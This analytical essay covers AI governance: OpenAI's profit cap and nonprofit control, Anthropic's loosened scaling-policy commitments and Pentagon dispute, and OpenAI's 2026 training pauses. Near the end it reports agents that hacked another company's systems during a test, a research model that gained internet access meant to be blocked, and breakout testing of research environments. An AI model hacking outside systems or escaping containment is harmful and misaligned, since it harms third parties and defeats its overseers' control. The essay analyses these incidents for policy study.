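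Even a clear separation rule can fail if a key term is read narrowly. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest. Three years later, the Supreme Court decided that owning shares in a coal company did not count as an interest in its coal. A railway could therefore keep its mines and still carry their coal by putting the mines in a subsidiary. An AI law would have to specify whether a cloud company may own shares in a developer, and how many.

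A rule separating AI businesses would also have to deal with contracts. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing in October 2025, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). A ban on shared ownership would leave such a contract in place, so much of the two companies' dependence on each other would remain.

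### Whether separation would make AI safer

Most of these proposals are meant to address market power. Narechania and Sitaraman worry about high prices, unfair treatment of rivals, inequality, national security and the political influence of a few companies. Preventing a catastrophe caused by a model is a different goal, and separating businesses could help or hinder it.

Separation could help with measurement. A cloud company meters its chips, so it is well placed to check whether a customer has exceeded a cap on training computation. If it trained no models and owned no part of a developer, it would have less reason to overlook a breach. But it would still want to keep the customer, and New York garages passed more cars in emissions tests when drivers could easily go elsewhere.

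The strongest safety objection to separating AI businesses is that, although it could give companies better incentives towards their customers, it could also increase their need to release models early. Google can postpone a model and rely on advertising revenue for a while, but a separate company that sells only models would lose far more from the same delay. Anthropic's dependence on recent models shows how severe that pressure can be.

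More competition could also speed up the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five usually raised the chance of disaster. But separating Google's cloud from its models would add developers only if fairer access to chips let newcomers catch up. Banning cloud companies from owning shares in developers might even slow the race by cutting off a major source of funds.

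Moving safety decisions out of commercial hands has the most direct connection to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI has tried a version of it.

### The cap of 2019

OpenAI's founders soon realized that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted. In 2019 they created a company that the nonprofit controlled but that could take investors' money. OpenAI announced that first-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

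The 100x cap applied only to the first round of investment. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the multiple had fallen to single digits, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

A fixed cap does not reduce investors' returns until the company does very well. The table shows how the original terms would affect an investor who put in $10 million.

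| Value of the stake without a cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The cap lowers investors' expected returns even before the company reaches these values. If they see a one-in-ten chance that their stake will be worth $10 billion, the cap lowers their expected return by $900 million. Because the cap is fixed, they would gain more from removing it as their expectations rise. New investors who dislike the terms can also invest in a rival that has no cap.

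OpenAI loosened the cap before removing it. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the cap rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, the cap would be about 6.2 times as high after ten years.

The cap also did little to discourage racing. An investor whose stake had grown 50-fold still gained from every further dollar of growth up to the limit, so the cap would have restrained investors' appetite for risk only near that point. It did nothing about founders' and researchers' desire to be first.

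### The board's five days

The hardest test of the nonprofit's control began on 17 November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on the board. It offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had expected to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

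A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety. But the episode showed that a board's legal power gives it little control if its staff can leave for a company with the money to employ them. A board trying to halt a dangerous project might face the same threat.

### From a cap to shares

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and to end the nonprofit's oversight of it. Investors were pressing for a simpler structure. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, could cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

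Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review in October 2024. Delaware law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". By then, OpenAI had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits that decision to pressure from both attorneys general.

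The October 2025 restructuring removed the cap. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, instead received about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion. That puts the whole company's value at about $500 billion. If OpenAI was worth about $3 billion when its first investors bought in, their stakes had grown by up to 167 times, before allowing for new shares issued since, so the cap may have been close to limiting their returns when OpenAI removed it.

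Whether the exchange was good for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps limited total payments to investors and staff to $1 trillion, a figure invented for illustration. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the caps and $260 billion from its shares. At about $1.35 trillion, it gets the same amount either way. At $10 trillion, it would get $9 trillion under the caps and only $2.6 trillion from its shares. The nonprofit therefore gave up the most in the scenario OpenAI had designed the cap for, in which AI makes its owners extraordinarily rich.

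### The attorneys general's conditions

The attorneys general attached conditions before agreeing not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

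Some of these conditions are precise, such as the one on who appoints directors. The most important one is a standard, because the agreement doesn't define "safety and security issues". A director could treat the choice of a release date as a safety decision or as an ordinary commercial one. The nonprofit's control also lasts only as long as it keeps a special class of shares, which its board can give up. California must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, but the agreement gives the state no explicit veto.

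In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the conversion, called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

### Control in practice

The safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested two model delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), which recounts his testimony, notes that outsiders do not know when or why the committee acted. Delays that hurt OpenAI's business would be much stronger evidence of the committee's independence than short delays at a convenient time.

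In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. The power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee's remit also covers development, but it is not public whether the committee knew of the earlier warning signs. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that ensures safety.

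The two boards also have mostly the same members. California's agreement gave the nonprofit a year to add a second director who would sit only on its board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, and put him on the safety committee. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. The review also cites business ties, including a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and two of his colleagues held shares.

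The nonprofit now stands to lose a lot of money if OpenAI is cautious. It has about $167 billion, mostly in OpenAI shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If a long delay reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, the nonprofit would have almost $17 billion less for medical research and its other causes. A director could sincerely see that as a loss to the mission.

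### Who can enforce the mission

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued to reverse the restructuring. He asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit and to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in California found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal (International Business Times UK, 2026, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*).

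Musk also owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyers presented this as his real motive. A rival has the money and the incentive to enforce a limit, but it may care more about weakening the company than protecting the mission. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* says the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Enforcement then falls mainly to the two attorneys general. California's attorney general has opened an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

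### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic uses a different kind of separation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, elects a majority of the company's directors, a power it gained in stages.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the company's board | Appoints and can remove all directors | Elects a majority |
| Financial stake | About 26 percent in October 2025 | None |
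| Direct power over releases | Its safety committee can halt them | None known |
| Outside enforcement | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | No comparable agreement known |

The trustees have less reason than OpenAI's nonprofit to worry about the share price, but they also have fewer direct powers. As far as is publicly known, they have used the trust only to choose directors, such as the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. There is no public record of the trust or its directors stopping a release. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework required the board to consult the trust about changes, but in February 2026 Anthropic still withdrew its promise to pause. The withdrawal shows that an independent trust does not guarantee that a particular limit will survive, though it does not prove that the trustees were powerless, since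 they may have agreed with the decision.

When Anthropic created the trust, it also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Owners can use such a provision to correct a trust whose trustees behave badly, but they could also use it to remove a trust that costs them too much money.

### Why control outlasted the cap

OpenAI's numerical profit cap disappeared, but its duty to put safety first, which is a matter of judgment, remained, so precision alone did not protect the cap. It mattered more who would defend it. OpenAI's leaders wanted to attract investors, who wanted unlimited returns. The cap was meant to benefit people everywhere, in a future that might never arrive, and they had no lobby comparable to the community banks that opposed Walmart.

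The attorneys general could have defended the cap, but Jennings's stated aims were to protect the safety mission, keep the nonprofit in control and make sure it received fair financial treatment. OpenAI could meet the last aim without the cap by giving the nonprofit shares of sufficient value. Control was harder to replace with a payment, and the attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit keep it.

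Keeping that control has also required little sacrifice so far. Investors lost nothing they could easily measure when the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, which would bring in owners with no attachment to the original mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's voting rights and the safety committee's contractual powers will remain in force after the sale.

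## Company promises to pause development or refuse military uses

OpenAI's nonprofit kept its control partly because two attorneys general insisted on it. No public official holds AI companies to most of the promises they make about their own conduct. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, is the fullest record of what happens to such promises. In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, it refused to give up two limits on military use, at considerable risk to its business.

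### The promise of 2023

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy from if-then commitments. If a model passed a stated level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It would pause if it could not put them in place in time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

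Anthropic hoped that its staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and that other companies would copy the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and GovAI counted 11 other companies with one by early 2026. Anthropic also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act, but this mostly did not happen.

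The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a narrow escape clause for an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and AI could help prevent it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its capability thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, it promised to press the US government for regulation.

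An ordinary competitor with weaker filters could have freed Anthropic from its 2024 promise, though not from its 2023 one. That condition is easy to meet when leads last only a few months. According to GovAI, the clause was in a footnote, which helps explain why so many people thought the promise was unconditional.

### Thresholds that moved as models approached them

Anthropic also changed what would trigger the safeguards and what they had to achieve. The table lists the main relaxations, taken from the company's change logs.

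| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more tests, and no longer to stricter safeguards | Models at that level would not need the stricter safeguards |
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger at this level |
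| February 2026 | No separate threshold for a model that can replace a junior researcher | Pre-set capability levels had proved ambiguous |

Two of these changes came just as a limit was about to matter. Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first had to comply with it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not replace a junior researcher, but admitted that such an ability was becoming harder to rule out. If a model had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to publish a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks after the announcement.

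The timing looks bad but is not conclusive, because a company learns most about a threshold when it gets close to it, as embryologists did when they could finally grow embryos to day 13. Anthropic also added requirements in these years, including a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and one for models that help moderately resourced states make weapons. It voluntarily wrote a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, which included some of what the missing case would have covered.

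The company also disclosed small breaches of its own policy. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It described the risk as minimal and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. That may be right, but Diane Vaughan found that NASA's safety margins shrank in the same way, with a sensible written reason for each step.

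### What version 3.0 kept

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the two separate.

| If AI can... | Anthropic will... | Every developer should make a strong argument that... |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain at least its ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
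| Replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same holds for well-funded groups |
| Sabotage important work that people rely on it to do | Report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk | The AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Greatly accelerate AI research | Finish security research projects, log its internal development, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings | States, insiders and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe |

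The right-hand column is much more demanding. In the last row, it would probably require level 4 security on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, a level meant to stop governments from stealing a model. It would also require controls that even the company's chief executive could not get around. Anthropic used to present some of these measures as its own obligations, but now says it will "strive to advance" them.

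GovAI describes this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same result if everyone had perfect information, but evidence about rivals is poor, so the company will usually stay at the level where it starts.

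In an appendix, Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. If it has a model that can greatly accelerate research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and it cannot. Neither commitment applies in a close race if even one rival with such a model cannot make the argument. The second might not apply even in a fairly careful industry. If each of five rivals independently had a four-in-five chance of making a strong argument, all five would do so only about a third of the time.

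### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced two kinds of publication. One is a Risk Report, issued every three to six months, in which the company explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The reports cover public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it.

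Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the risk. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand a review in other cases, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements. These rules are better than the old arrangement in Gujarat, where factories picked their own auditors. But Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, and nobody checks a random sample of their work.

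Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals on which the company grades itself. One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. The goal was more informative than a general pledge to improve because it was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it. Failure would have caused the company some embarrassment but would not have reduced its sales.

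### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main argument, that slowing down alone would leave less careful companies in front, has some support in the race models. In Gan's model, one company slowing down achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. But that is still some benefit, and the escape clause already covered the case in which a rival was racing ahead without safeguards. GovAI also replied that a company with this view should push harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

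Anthropic's second reason was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, but its own experience weakens this argument. In 2025 it could not establish that its models had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and it applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution. It could do so because the safeguards were manageable. Ambiguity becomes a reason to abandon a threshold mainly when responding to a false alarm would be very burdensome.

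Anthropic also said that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND's judgment that the highest level of security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Although this is a good reason not to promise the safeguards, it is a weak argument against promising a pause, which was meant for exactly the situation in which Anthropic could not build them. The company said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

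The most interesting reason to drop a promise to pause is that the promise can discourage honesty. If a company must stop selling once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, its managers have a reason not to declare it. German banks had a similar reason to underestimate the risk of their loans. Removing the penalty makes it easier for managers to be candid, but so would letting someone else decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, which would not require giving up the pause.

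GovAI's commentary favors the update, after an initially negative reaction. It describes three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and publish more. It prefers the last, partly on the grounds that a pause had never seemed likely. It still predicts that the change will make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. It also raises the concern that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and notes that Anthropic would largely be evaluating its own work.

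Self-grading is less of a problem if outsiders can see enough to contradict the company. In November 2026 one outside reviewer partly did.

### The threshold Anthropic met

The threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, probably because of AI itself. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of the methods that use it each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At twice that pace, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain.

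In July 2026 Anthropic clarified what would count as meeting the threshold. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, and AI tools brought it back to normal, the tools would have doubled the speed of research. The company would still not consider the threshold met, because the overall trend might only have continued. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder to reach.

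METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, then examined the company's August Risk Report with access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as in an earlier period, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of two is near the middle of that range, so even a precise threshold left it unclear whether the models had crossed it.

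Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and companies that hide important facts from investors can be sued, so securities law may have prompted the disclosure as much as the new policy did.

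Under the old policy, a model with this ability would have required stronger safeguards or a pause. The new policy required Anthropic to pursue its Roadmap goals and to submit its next Risk Report to outside review if the report was heavily redacted. Anthropic had to delay only if one of the conditions about competitors applied.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next training run by six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to move technical staff to safety work and protect its models better against theft. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Amodei called the delay a precaution and said that no particular safety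 or security risk had caused it.

Anthropic's six-week pause is the best evidence that a developer may stop without having promised to. The company had said since April that it remained free to pause at any time. But it was also free to resume, and six weeks is only about a third of the four months by which downloadable models trail the best closed ones. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or taken it as a sign that the next model was powerful, and a year-long pause would be a harder test of their support.

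### Whether the old promise ever bound

The safeguard requirement was a binding limit, though its burden at ASL-3 was moderate. Anthropic says the policy made work on safeguards a priority for a large and growing staff.

There is no public record that the promise ever forced Anthropic to pause. By the company's own account, when it dropped the promise it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued. The threat of a pause plausibly got the ASL-3 safeguards built, so a supporter could say that the promise worked at that level. For the higher levels, a pause became too damaging to the company for the threat to be believable, and Anthropic removed it.

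### Other companies' frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises. Seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators for the index.

The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and on 18 November 2026 it published a statement condemning Anthropic for pursuing AI that can build itself. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the statement also called for limits on Anthropic's political influence, and its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. The institute's views could affect which indicators it chooses and how it presents the results. They matter less when it reports that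 a company changed its policy, because anyone can check that by comparing the versions.

Anthropic's change logs support the finding in its case. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both companies had these escape clauses a year before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in 2026, so they were not following that decision. They may have been responding to the same competitive pressure, or to the wider clause that Anthropic adopted in 2024.

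### Limits on military use

Companies have also loosened their limits on military uses. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said that some national security work fitted its mission. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped those promises in February 2025, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI.

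Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. But it refused to let them be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes what happened when the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use" and Anthropic would not agree.

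On 27 February 2026, three days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formalized the decision on 3 March. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive this "supply chain risk" label (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

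The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside the label under one of the laws, which applies only if there is a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a product. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

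On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The law behind this label covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority decided that Anthropic had done this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law was meant for a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

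The ruling gives companies a reason not to train restrictions into their models, even though such restrictions are harder to evade than contract terms. A trained-in restriction can now count against a company when it sells to the Pentagon.

### Why the refusals held

The two refusals cost less than a long pause might have. The Pentagon contract was worth about 0.6 percent of the revenue Anthropic booked in the first nine months of 2026. The label put more revenue at risk because it also affected defence contractors, but Anthropic could keep training new models and selling them to everyone else. A company that pauses puts most of its revenue at risk, since most of it comes from recent models.

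It was also easier to judge whether Anthropic had kept to its refusals. "Mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" leave some room for argument, but the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop the restrictions altogether, and everyone would have known if it had. The promise to pause depended on whether safeguards were adequate for a level of danger that nobody could measure well, so Anthropic could abandon the promise before any model clearly triggered it.

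Cost and clarity do not explain everything, because the collective action argument also applies to the refusals. If Anthropic will not supply a tool for surveillance, the Pentagon can ask a competitor, and Americans may be no better protected. Anthropic could still reasonably treat the cases differently. It had promised to pause to reduce a danger to the world, and it came to believe that pausing alone might increase that danger. The refusals are meant to limit what Anthropic itself takes part in, and they still do that if a rival agrees to do the work.

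In the dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic faced a public demand from a single customer, and giving in could have made staff and other customers trust it less. Pressure to drop the promise to pause development came from many competitors, none of which had to ask for anything. OpenAI and Google loosened their military limits without facing such a public ultimatum, which suggests that the chance to win business can weaken a limit more easily than an open threat can.

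## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the training pauses of 2026

No model had clearly triggered Anthropic's promise to pause when the company dropped it. OpenAI kept a similar promise in its safety framework, and in August 2026 its model Astra came close enough to the stated limit that the company had to respond. This is the clearest case so far of an AI developer reaching its own tripwire.

### What OpenAI had promised

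The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. The concern is severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

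Once a model reaches High, OpenAI may not release it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Critical, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In 2025 the company had not yet specified those safeguards, so it promised that if a model reached Critical, it would "halt further development" until it had.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

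A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group and makes the final decision, if necessary without the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Unless the board steps in, the chief executive, who is also responsible for OpenAI's commercial success, decides when a halt begins and ends.

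The escape clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2024 clause was looser because it applied even when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. OpenAI did not invoke its clause when it announced its decisions about Astra. However, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a careless rival could affect a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

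OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and uses the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### From warning to release in 27 days

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House it would delay the release.

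On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider interruption. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with paused work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

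OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it formally designated Astra as Critical and announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and experts had watched it find previously unknown flaws in well-protected software.

OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to give more cyber defenders access later.

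OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the warning and two days after the formal designation. The delay may have been shorter than 27 days, because OpenAI had not announced a release date before the warning.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI had meant to block. The company stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, then resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found.

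OpenAI also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI gave Astra as an example of a model it was holding back until its safety standards were met.

The November statement also describes a new process in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff and another before public release. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the statement, adds that a central control can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. If it is reliable, this control makes a short pause easier to carry out, but it doesn't make managers more willing to order one.

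### What the pauses cost

The clearest figure OpenAI has given is for monitoring. In August it estimated that checking its models' reasoning and actions adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors, meaning the computing power models use to produce answers and take actions. The percentage applies only to that monitored compute, not OpenAI's whole computing budget, and it varies a lot by type of work.

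OpenAI also said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving an amount. In an essay of 30 November, it said the September pause had hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Outsiders cannot check these claims, and a company has reason to emphasise what it gives up by being cautious. But some cost is very likely, because Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips, and earned nothing from customers while the company held it back.

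OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors would also burden customers by sometimes slowing or stopping legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. If those interruptions drive customers to rivals, OpenAI will have a commercial reason to loosen the monitors.

### A stated way in, a vague way out

The entry condition was fairly specific. OpenAI could compare Astra's results with a written description, though this still required judgment because the framework does not say how many systems count as "many". The company also imposed restrictions because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, 25 days before it concluded that it had.

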